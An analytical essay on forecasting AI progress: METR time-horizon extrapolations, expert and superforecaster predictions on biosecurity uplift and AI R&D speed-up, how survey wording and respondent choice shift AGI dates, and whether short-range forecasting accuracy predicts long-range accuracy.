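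The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. AI agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon of two hours doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance of completing each two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so an employee who already knows the code would usually need less time.

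### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the time to reach a target is:

months to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel estimated when AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, which left log₂(8/1.5) ≈ 2.4 doublings to reach 8 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a record of 3.1 hours, which left 1.4 doublings.

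| Record | Doublings needed | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 hours, 20 April 2026 | 2.4 | 10 months (February 2027) | 17 months (September 2027) |
| 3.1 hours, 8 May 2026 | 1.4 | 5 months (October 2026) | 10 months (February 2027) |

The seven-month rate comes from the original paper by Kwa and colleagues. Progress later sped up. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days (a little over four months) in 2025 up to August.

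The panel expected much slower progress than either rate implies. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median dates of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. If these dates mean the end of each year, a 1.5-hour horizon would have to double every 23 months to match the experts' date, every 13 months for the superforecasters' and every 58 months for the public's.

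The experts' answer is also hard to reconcile with their own forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026. Going from there to eight hours over the next four years takes only 1.2 doublings, or one every 39 months, whereas they expected the horizon to double about every seven months in the year before. Some may have expected progress to hit an obstacle. Others may have treated eight-hour tasks as roughly equivalent to a day's work in a real job, which is much harder, or chosen a round year.

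An earlier starting point allows a rough check of the formula. Starting from GPT-5's 25 minutes in August 2025, doubling every seven months gives about an hour after nine months, and doubling every four months gives about two hours. The record in May 2026 was 3 hours 6 minutes, so even the faster rate was too slow. However, this compares only two points on a noisy trend, and steeper curves have predicted too much progress. A reply to tdo's post pointed out that the original graph for *AI 2027* reached four hours at 80% reliability by the end of 2025. The record was still 1.5 hours the following April.

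METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If the 50% horizon is a 40-hour week, and the 80% horizon is shorter by the same factor as for GPT-5, then the 80% horizon is about seven hours. That would put AI very close to the panel's target four years before the experts' date and about when the four-month extrapolation predicted.

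### How accurate is a long horizon?

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The problem began when there were too few tasks left that models found difficult. Most of the tasks behind METR's first estimates took people eight hours or less, as METR (2026) explained in a February progress report. A larger set, which METR (2026) had introduced in January, raised the number of tasks that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. By May this was no longer enough, and METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

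When a model solves nearly everything, the point where its curve crosses 50% depends on the few long tasks that remain. This is why the interval for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or more than a year of progress at the four-month doubling rate. The November update added much longer tasks, but most of their human times are estimates, because paying several professionals to spend weeks on the same problem is expensive.

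Errors in the recorded times that people take to complete tasks affect the horizons more than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in those times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the recorded times were all too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from each other, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, which would move a forecast date by about five months if horizons double every four months.

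A bias that grows with task length would be more serious. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest contractors, for example, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for short tasks, and the measured trend would be too slow. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this with the public data.

Doublings may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks which take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks which take 30, but that difficulty rises steadily above 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best 80% horizon was still below 30 minutes in August 2025, so some of the progress up to then was easier. The trend sped up afterwards,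 although one might have expected it to slow down.

### Tidy tasks and real work

A more serious doubt is whether success on METR's tasks shows that AI can do research. The original tasks have clear instructions and a result that a computer can check, and most research has neither. Models are also easier to train on problems with checkable answers, so they may improve faster on such tasks than on the rest of a researcher's work.

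METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They have improved somewhat at designing evaluations. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was graded "borderline above the bar", according to Faisal, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. METR has too few judgement tasks to estimate a doubling time for them.

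Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a stronger case against extrapolating from the horizon, using data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs on the companies' own work. By his calculations, which Faisal summarises, the 80% horizon on real tasks is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He uses the same models' results on other benchmarks to estimate their horizons on METR's tasks, which come out 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do worse on the tasks its employees give them than on METR's original ones.

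However, the 80% figure is very sensitive to flaws in the tasks. If 15% of the tasks that employees assign are impossible as described, an AI would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which would make its horizon look very short. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic, which has published much less data of this kind, is far ahead of the other two companies.

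Even if Naam's ratios are right, their effect on a forecast depends on whether horizons on real work grow as fast as horizons on METR's tasks. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If both horizons double every 3.6 months, AI would reach any given horizon on real work about 18 months after reaching it on METR's tasks, a short delay compared with most disagreements about AI timelines. If horizons on real work grow much more slowly, the delay could be many years. Naam believes they do, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew slowly between June and October 2026, but four months is a short period for estimating a trend.

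### A written test in virology

In biology, researchers have mostly asked people for forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated when AI might acquire each of 13 abilities and how each would change the risk of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people.

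One of these abilities was to match the best of five teams of virologists on a written test about problems with experiments. Most participants didn't expect this until after 2030. The institute then ran the comparison with SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risk, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the top team by April 2025. Those forecasts were at least five years too late, although participants had made them only months earlier. AI had probably also reached a second ability on the list, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

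The test mattered because the experts had linked its result to the risk of such an epidemic. The median expert put that risk at 0.3% in 2028, and at 1.5% if AI could match the virologists. Experts thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, their median estimate was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if developers prevented misuse of their models and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

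A later survey suggests that people's estimates didn't rise this much when AI passed the test. In the second half of 2025, when AI had already matched the virologists, the institute asked 77 experts and superforecasters about a similar epidemic in 2028. Their median estimate was again 0.3%, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. The two groups had different members, which limits the comparison, but the result fits the idea that people attach great importance to a test while it seems far off, and less once a model has passed it and nothing terrible has happened.

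### A trial with novices

The 77 people in the later survey were 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their main job was to predict the results of a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial measured uplift, which is how much AI improves people's performance. It gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to complete three core tasks with minimal instructions. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use AI models available in the summer of 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the forecasts with the results.

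| Group | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the other two groups. Superforecasters predicted success rates most accurately and virologists least accurately, perhaps because people who do this work every day forget how hard it is for a beginner. But with only 17 virologists, none of the differences between groups was statistically significant. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasts, the ranking stayed the same in more than 75% of the samples, so the ranking is likely but not certain.

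The ranking also changes if we compare how much people expected AI to help. The virologists' medians imply that AI would multiply success by 1.3, which is closer to the actual ratio than the superforecasters' 2.0. This is only a rough guide, because the ratio of two medians may not match what a typical virologist expected. Developers' biological thresholds are about how much AI helps, so being right only about AI's benefit may be more useful than being right only about novices.

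The trial was also small, with four successes among 77 people with AI and five among 76 without it. Four successes are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 13% with AI, so the result clearly contradicts the median forecast of 27% but doesn't rule out that AI doubled the novices' chances. When Active Site's researchers combined partial results from all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

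Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, this time knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of an epidemic, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These increases are very small for a period in which AI is likely to improve greatly. The forecasts may be right if manual skill is the main obstacle, but the forecasters had just overestimated AI and may have corrected too far.

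### Why the two errors went in opposite directions

The virology test measured AI working alone on written questions. Models had learned from a vast amount of scientific text, and answering required no manual work, equipment or spare time. As in most benchmark contests since 2021, scores rose faster than forecasters expected. Some forecasters may also have assumed that matching top virologists on a difficult test required most of a good virologist's abilities, and so predicted when AI would have those abilities instead.

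The trial measured what beginners could do with AI's help. A correct answer was useful to them only if they asked the right question, recognised bad advice and carried out the steps properly. The models already existed, so the forecasters didn't have to predict progress. They overestimated the practical value of the models' knowledge. They also overestimated what beginners could do on their own, since their forecast for the group without AI was nearly twice the actual rate.

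This explains how someone can underestimate how fast AI's abilities will improve and overestimate how fast its effects will follow, without contradicting themselves. The pattern doesn't always hold, since the AI Digest respondents underestimated the AI companies' revenue. Customers can pay for AI wherever it is useful, whereas a novice had to complete every core task to count as a success. If AI raises the chance of success on each of three tasks from 40% to 50%, the chance of completing all three rises only from 6.4% to 12.5%.

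The two studies also show how a proxy can mislead. AI in April 2025 looked as useful as a team of virologists on the written test, but the models available to novices that summer made no detectable difference to whether they completed the practical work. A developer that used only the written test would have raised its safeguards early, which is the safer mistake. A developer that used only the novice trial could raise them too late, because the trial did not measure how much AI helps people who already have laboratory skills.

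### Will AI speed up AI research?

In 2025 METR worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey about the research threshold. Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. All the experts had forecast AI trends before, but only about half had a research background in the field.

The survey defined "three times as fast" in terms of effective compute, which combines computing power with better methods. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an older one, and its methods need only half as much computing power to reach the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

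The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. The organisers also asked what chance they would give it if AI outdid human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians then became 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters, so most of the disagreement disappeared. Taken literally, the experts' nearly unchanged median would mean that they either considered the achievement almost certain already or thought it would reveal almost nothing about the pace of progress. But with eight people, individual answers can easily change more than the median does.

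The horizon formula gives a rough date for month-long projects. A working month is about 167 hours, just over two doublings from the 40 hours that METR's update reported in November 2026. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach that length around the middle of 2027. But this date applies to tidy tasks, and the survey specified open-ended research, where METR found models much weaker.

METR's estimate that Anthropic has doubled its pace is based on a measured factor of 1.9 on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may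 have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

None of these figures meets the survey's condition, which requires progress to average three times its baseline rate over two full years before 2029. The last qualifying period starts at the beginning of 2027. If progress is twice as fast as the baseline at that point and accelerates steadily, it would have to be four times as fast by the end of 2028 to average three. Starting from 1.4 times, it would have to reach 4.6. The comparison is loose because METR measured the speed-up against 2024 and 2025, when progress was probably already faster than in the survey's baseline years, and because a benchmark index isn't the same as effective compute. Still, a doubling at one leading company a year after the survey makes the superforecasters' 8% look low, and the experts' 20% is easier to defend.

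The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. They estimated the chance of several extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Asking both groups to assume that AI progress had become three or ten times as fast didn't close the gap. Most of the experts took such a speed-up to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes.

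## How much do the answers depend on the wording and on who is asked?

In the pilot survey on faster AI progress, experts and superforecasters answered the same questions. Long-run forecasts from different surveys are harder to compare, because the organisers defined the goal differently and asked different kinds of people. The medians below range from 2030 to 2061.

| Survey | Who answered | What machines must be able to do | Median date |
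| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012–13 | 170 people, many from a conference on AGI | Most human professions, as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| 2016 | Machine-learning authors | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers (HLMI) | 2061 |
| 2019 | Machine-learning authors | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 |
| 2022 | Machine-learning authors | HLMI | 2060 |
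| 2023 | Authors from a wider range of AI venues | HLMI | 2047 |
| Around the start of 2025 | AI Digest readers | HLMI | 2030 |
| April–May 2026 | Experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | Nearly all non-physical work (AGI) | 2050, if before 2100 |
| April–May 2026 | Superforecasters on the same panel | AGI | 2047, if before 2100 |

The HLMI dates for 2016, 2022 and 2023 are comparable because Grace and colleagues used the same definition and method of combining answers each time. The date barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier over the next 14 months, which included the launch of ChatGPT. The four publication venues added in 2023 don't explain this shift, because researchers who had published at the two original conferences gave a date within about three months of everyone else's.

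The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues set a lower standard than the 2016 survey, requiring machines to do only 90% of tasks and setting no condition on cost. Its respondents should therefore have given an earlier date, but they gave almost the same one. Perhaps they expected slower progress than the 2016 respondents did, or perhaps people answer a general question about human-level AI without paying much attention to the definition.

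AI Digest's readers also answered a question about HLMI, but they were a different kind of group from the 2023 researchers and answered more than a year later. The table can't show how much of the 17-year difference comes from the group and how much from the timing.

The 2026 panel's dates need the most adjustment. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a system on sale that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This definition excludes physical work and allows machines to cost more than people, so AGI should arrive before HLMI. However, the panel was asked to forecast when more than half its members would agree that AGI exists, which could be years after AGI arrives.

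The panel's dates also assume that this happens before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance and, if it does happen, a 50% chance that it happens by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). That is halfway between the two estimates, which gives a date of about 2057. This date is fairer to compare with the researchers' medians, which count people who answered "never". The panel answered before AI settled two Millennium Prize problems in the autumn, so its members might give earlier dates now.

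### Every task or every job

The researcher surveys asked some people about HLMI and others about full automation of labour. The second group gave far later dates every time.

| Survey | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation (full automation) | Gap in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as examining patients, operating and writing notes. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do the surgeon's whole job. Full automation of occupations should therefore come no later than HLMI, and might come earlier, since people also do things that belong to no occupation. Each person answered only one of the questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But the organisers assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held much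 the same views.

The preceding questions may explain much of the gap. Before estimating a date for full automation, people estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. They therefore had a hard case in mind, whereas people asked about "every task" may have pictured a typical one.

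In 2023, respondents most often named computing and mathematical jobs as the hard cases, followed by jobs in science. Many apparently chose work much like their own. Researchers' milestone forecasts for mathematics also turned out to be decades too late, which is a reason to doubt the later dates.

Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that no major disruption would halt science. This could explain some of the 69-year difference, but hardly all of it. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a forecast review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that respondents may imagine people still working in a few jobs, such as the priesthood, after machines have become better at everything. Both definitions exclude such advantages of being human, but respondents may not have kept this in mind. Another explanation the review suggests is that they didn't think carefully.

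Grace and colleagues had a third estimate for 2023, from the question about fractional progress. Extending each researcher's answer at a constant pace gave a median of 19 years to human-level ability in their own area. The same survey implies waits of 19, 24 or 93 years, depending on whether the question is about the researcher's own area, all tasks or all occupations.

### Naming a year or naming a probability

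People give different dates for the same event depending on which number they are asked for. AI Impacts (2022) used the same two formats for HLMI as for the milestones, except that the longest period was 40 years instead of 50. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the median answers to the same questions in the 2023 round.

| Probability of HLMI | Median number of years given | Years from the survey | Median probability given |
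| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 5 | 10 | 10% |
| 50% | 20 | 20 | 30% |
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 50% |

If half of researchers think HLMI has at least a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, then half should give a probability of at least 50% when asked about 20 years. The median probability should then be 50%, but it was 30%. AI Impacts found the same inconsistency in 2016. Researchers' median estimate for when HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving was 40 years, but their median probability of HLMI within 40 years was 30%.

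In all the surveys for which the effect is published, people predicted a shorter wait when asked for years than when asked for probabilities. The regression in Grace and colleagues' 2016 study implies a wait about 29% shorter. In the 2023 survey, the wait was half as long, at 17 years instead of 34. Zhang and colleagues report that it was 57% shorter in 2019, but they seem to have misread their regression, which predicts the logarithm of the wait. A coefficient of −0.57 means the wait was 57% as long, or 43% shorter.

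Nobody has established the cause. Asking for the year by which HLMI has a 90% chance of arriving assumes that there is such a year, which leaves sceptics little room to say that it may never come. People given a list of 10, 20 and 40 years may start with a low probability and spread their answers out from there. Both sets of medians are round numbers at fairly regular steps, which fits Alexander's suspicion that people choose answers that sound reasonable.

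The wording of the question about jobs has a larger effect among people who give probabilities. AI Impacts reported that in 2016 these respondents gave a 10% chance that machines would do every task within 20 years and a 0.01% chance that machines would do every occupation. In 2023 the medians were 30% and 2%.

Grace and colleagues knew of no clear evidence on which format produces more accurate forecasts, so they combined the two. This allows fair comparisons between years as long as the mix stays the same, though the inconsistency remains. The format can't explain why forecasts moved earlier after 2022, because even the more pessimistic format gave a wait of 34 years in 2023, shorter than the combined wait of about 37 years in 2022.

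### From three answers to one date

Analysts can combine answers from people who named years with answers from people who named probabilities by fitting a curve to each person's three answers. Grace and colleagues used a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable numbers, one for the curve's shape and one for how far it stretches over time. For each person, they chose the pair that minimized the squared gaps between the curve and the three answers.

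A gamma curve has only two parameters, so it can't always match a respondent's three answers. It fits well for someone who gives the 2023 medians of 5, 20 and 50 years, since a curve that reaches 50% at 20 years can reach 10% at about 5 years and 90% at about 53. But Adamczewski found one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years and whose fitted curve gave 99.98%. The gap is only ten percentage points, so it adds little to the squared error, but it changes the odds from 9 to 1 to about 7,000 to 1. Such bad fits matter little once analysts combine thousands of answers. When Adamczewski tried curves that pass exactly through all three points, the overall result hardly changed.

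The method of combining people's answers matters more. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 1%, 10% and 80%. The mean is 30% and the median is 10%. For 2100, they say 20%, 95% and 100%, so the mean is 72% and the median is 95%. The median curve starts lower and finishes higher, so it makes the group look more certain about when HLMI will arrive. Grace and colleagues used the mean. Adamczewski prefers the median but has very little confidence that it is better.

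He also combined the answers about tasks and occupations, giving them equal weight, because he regards them as two ways of asking the same question.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks only, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations only, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

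(His recalculation gives 2110 for occupations, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

Adamczewski's headline date is 26 years later than the familiar 2047, almost entirely because he included the people who answered about occupations. When he analysed the two questions separately, his statistical method gave median years very similar to the original ones. However, the choice of mean or median has a large effect on the 20% and 80% dates.

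Adamczewski argues for a single figure because readers will otherwise choose the one they like. He checked 20 papers that cited the 2023 survey and found that seven gave at least one of the two dates. Six of those gave only the date for tasks, and the seventh gave both. Such selective quoting is a good reason to report both dates, but 2073 is a compromise between two inconsistent sets of answers, and few respondents may believe it. Adamczewski would rather people quoted the 20% and 80% dates.

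He also recommends showing how much the experts disagree. On his combined curves, a quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance of full automation by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. The narrow band around the curve in the original charts shows only how precisely the survey measured the average, though it is easy to mistake for the spread of opinion.

The 2016 survey has also produced three different medians for HLMI, depending on the method of analysis. Grace and colleagues averaged the fitted curves and got 2061. Zhang and colleagues took the median of the curves' two parameters and got 2058. AI Impacts took the median answer among respondents who named years and got 2057. These differences are small compared with those due to wording, but a shift of two or three years between surveys may come entirely from differences in analysis.

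### The panel's three scenarios

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's first survey included a question that even its authors misdescribed. Members read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant. In the rapid one, it can write prizewinning novels and compress years of research into weeks. Members then estimated what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

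The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues first reported as the chance that the world would most closely match that scenario. A footnote described a third version, the probability that the panel would choose the rapid scenario.

Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the problem, and titotal worked through the consequences in *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*. A simplified version of the argument shows how an expert's best answer can differ from her own probability of rapid progress. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%. The organisers penalised squared errors, so 36% is her best answer. If they had penalised the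 absolute size of the error, her best answer would be 20%, the share she expects in the likelier case that progress isn't rapid.

The calculation doesn't work in reverse either. Another expert might consider rapid progress impossible and still answer 23%, because she thinks about a quarter of her colleagues will say "rapid" whatever happens.

Most members probably didn't do any such calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what to estimate. At least one superforecaster later said he had misread it. Some people, though nobody can tell how many, may therefore have given their own probability of rapid progress, which would make the original report accidentally right about them.

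The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the design because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but the institute can count the panel's votes and reward accurate forecasts. It also argued that other evidence supported the report's main findings. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows how likely the experts thought rapid progress was. titotal suggests asking for that probability directly and adding a separate question about the panel's vote, which the organisers can score.

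Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario already assumed a lot of progress, so calling it "slow" might have raised people's expectations. Later events have weakened this criticism. In the slow scenario, AI still rarely finds new and workable solutions to difficult problems in 2030, but actual AI systems were solving famous ones by the autumn of 2026. The scenario's household robots, which can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, are a better example of an ambitious assumption.

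### Who answers

The choice of respondents can affect the predicted date, as shown by the 2012–13 survey of four groups of experts that Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, pointed out that the largest group, 72 of the 170 respondents, had attended a conference on AGI. This group also had the highest response rate. Only 29 respondents came from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors.

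Walsh used nearly the same definition but surveyed a broader range of specialists. The median date was 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists, at least a decade later than Müller and Bostrom's range. AI had advanced quickly between the two surveys, which should have made the forecasts earlier, so the difference probably comes from who answered.

Forecasters differ in the same way. According to 80,000 Hours, 33 superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. In 2023 Samotsvety, whose members are much more interested in AI, gave about a 28% chance by 2030, using the same definition. Some of the gap reflects the arrival of ChatGPT, since Samotsvety's 2022 forecasts had given later dates. But the dates alone aren't enough to tell whether a group that has chosen to follow AI closely is better informed, more inclined to expect dramatic progress, or both.

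The researcher surveys try to avoid this problem by inviting authors whether or not they are interested in AGI. Their response rates are low, which is typical for surveys of this size, and this matters only if the people who replied think differently from those who didn't.

Academics were more likely than people in industry to reply to both the 2019 and 2023 surveys. This would distort the forecast date for HLMI only if the two groups expected it at different times, and Zhang and colleagues detected no such difference in 2019. But both surveys treat industry as one group, so they can't show whether staff at the few leading laboratories expect HLMI sooner.

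In the 2016 survey, non-respondents had on average 65% more citations than respondents and had spent 11.1 years in the field, compared with 8.6. Grace and colleagues call these differences small, but they seem larger than that. They are still unlikely to have changed the result much, because neither citations nor seniority predicted when respondents expected high-level machine intelligence.

The region where researchers took their first degree mattered far more. In 2016, those who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, compared with 74 for those who had studied in North America. The gap appeared again in 2019 and 2023, although by 2023 people educated in Asia expected HLMI only 11 years earlier than everyone else combined. Researchers in Asia were 84% as likely to reply to that survey as the average person invited. Correcting for this would increase their share of the answers from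 about 39% to 46%, which would bring the overall date forward by roughly 0.8 years (0.07 × 11).

These checks make a large bias from nationality or seniority unlikely. They can't show whether researchers' views on HLMI affected who responded, because nobody knows when the non-respondents expect it. For example, researchers who find the subject silly may ignore the invitation.

### Asking the same people again

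When a survey samples new people each time, its answers may shift because researchers changed their minds or because different people replied. To separate these two causes, Zhang and colleagues went back in 2019 to all 352 people who had answered in 2016. They received 84 replies and could match 49 of them to complete earlier answers. These 49 people saw the original definition of HLMI and the same question format as in 2016.

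| Group | 2016 answer | 2019 answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate samples, with a lower standard in 2019 | 2058 | 2060 |
| The same 49 people, with the original definition | 2062 | 2076 |

The separate samples suggest that opinion hardly changed, while the repeat respondents' forecast moved to a date 14 years later. Someone who answered "46 years" each time would have moved the date by about three years simply because time had passed, so most of the shift was a real increase in the expected wait.

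But 49 people are too few to be sure of this, and the overall change was not statistically significant. It appeared mainly among people who gave probabilities (p = 0.03 when tested separately) rather than those who named years (p = 0.86). The result counts against the idea that individual researchers were moving towards earlier dates for HLMI before 2020, but it doesn't show that they became more pessimistic.

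Some of the apparent change of opinion in the milestone forecasts may also have been a change in who answered. In 2019, new respondents gave earlier dates for most tasks than previous respondents had, but the repeat respondents who named years expected longer waits than they had before. Stricter wording could explain the longer waits, but the new respondents had the same wording. This evidence is limited because fewer than ten people answered twice about any one milestone.

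The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel can be used to study this with more people, because it repeats questions to the same members. In 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Of the participants, 15% raised their rating by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

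## Does accuracy about next year vouch for forecasts about decades ahead?

Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 before 2050. Anyone deciding now whether to believe one needs other evidence, and the obvious candidate is the forecaster's record on questions that resolve sooner.

Short-range results often can't distinguish between forecasts that are far apart in the long run. Suppose one forecaster expects some measure of AI ability to double every 12 months and another expects it to double every 14. For the first year they predict rises of 100% and 81%, and ordinary measurement error could hide the difference. After 20 years their predictions differ by a factor of about seven. Both forecasters also assume that the trend will last, and one year of results can't show whether it will.

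### Accurate forecasters, ordinary opinions

The Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant correlation between short-range accuracy and estimates of long-run risk up to 2100 among participants in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It divided the participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared the groups' risk estimates. The correlations were all close to zero.

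So short-term accuracy doesn't yet help anyone choose between the participants' views of 2100. People who forecast well over two years may still be better at forecasting over 80. The institute compared short-term accuracy with opinions about 2100, and nobody knows how accurate those opinions are. Skilled forecasters might, for instance, have the same average view as unskilled ones but stay closer to it, which a correlation wouldn't show.

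The test was also weak, because scores on 38 questions contain a lot of luck and the groups in the tournament differed very little in accuracy. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and a long-run view would appear as 0.15 (0.3 × √0.25). That is about the smallest correlation distinguishable from zero in a study of 169 people, and many participants dropped out before the end.

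More short-range questions might not help much, because people with opposite views of 2100 largely agree about the next few years. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most convinced of AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the discussion below it, the most and least worried participants agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-range indicators. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence to confirm their views when they are less likely to be embarrassed by the result. But even without that bias, someone who expects AI to change the world suddenly in the 2040s should make unremarkable forecasts for next year.

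The next large batch of the tournament's questions resolves in 2030, and the institute plans to compare accuracy then with accuracy in 2024 and, eventually, 2050. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, their Brier scores on this question will be 0.98 and 0.83, so the experts will have been less wrong than the superforecasters but still far off.

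### A test over 25 years

The best evidence on whether forecasting skill extends to longer horizons comes from world politics. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock asked small groups of specialists and generalists how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that national borders would change. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers after the last came due in 2022 (*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, 2024).

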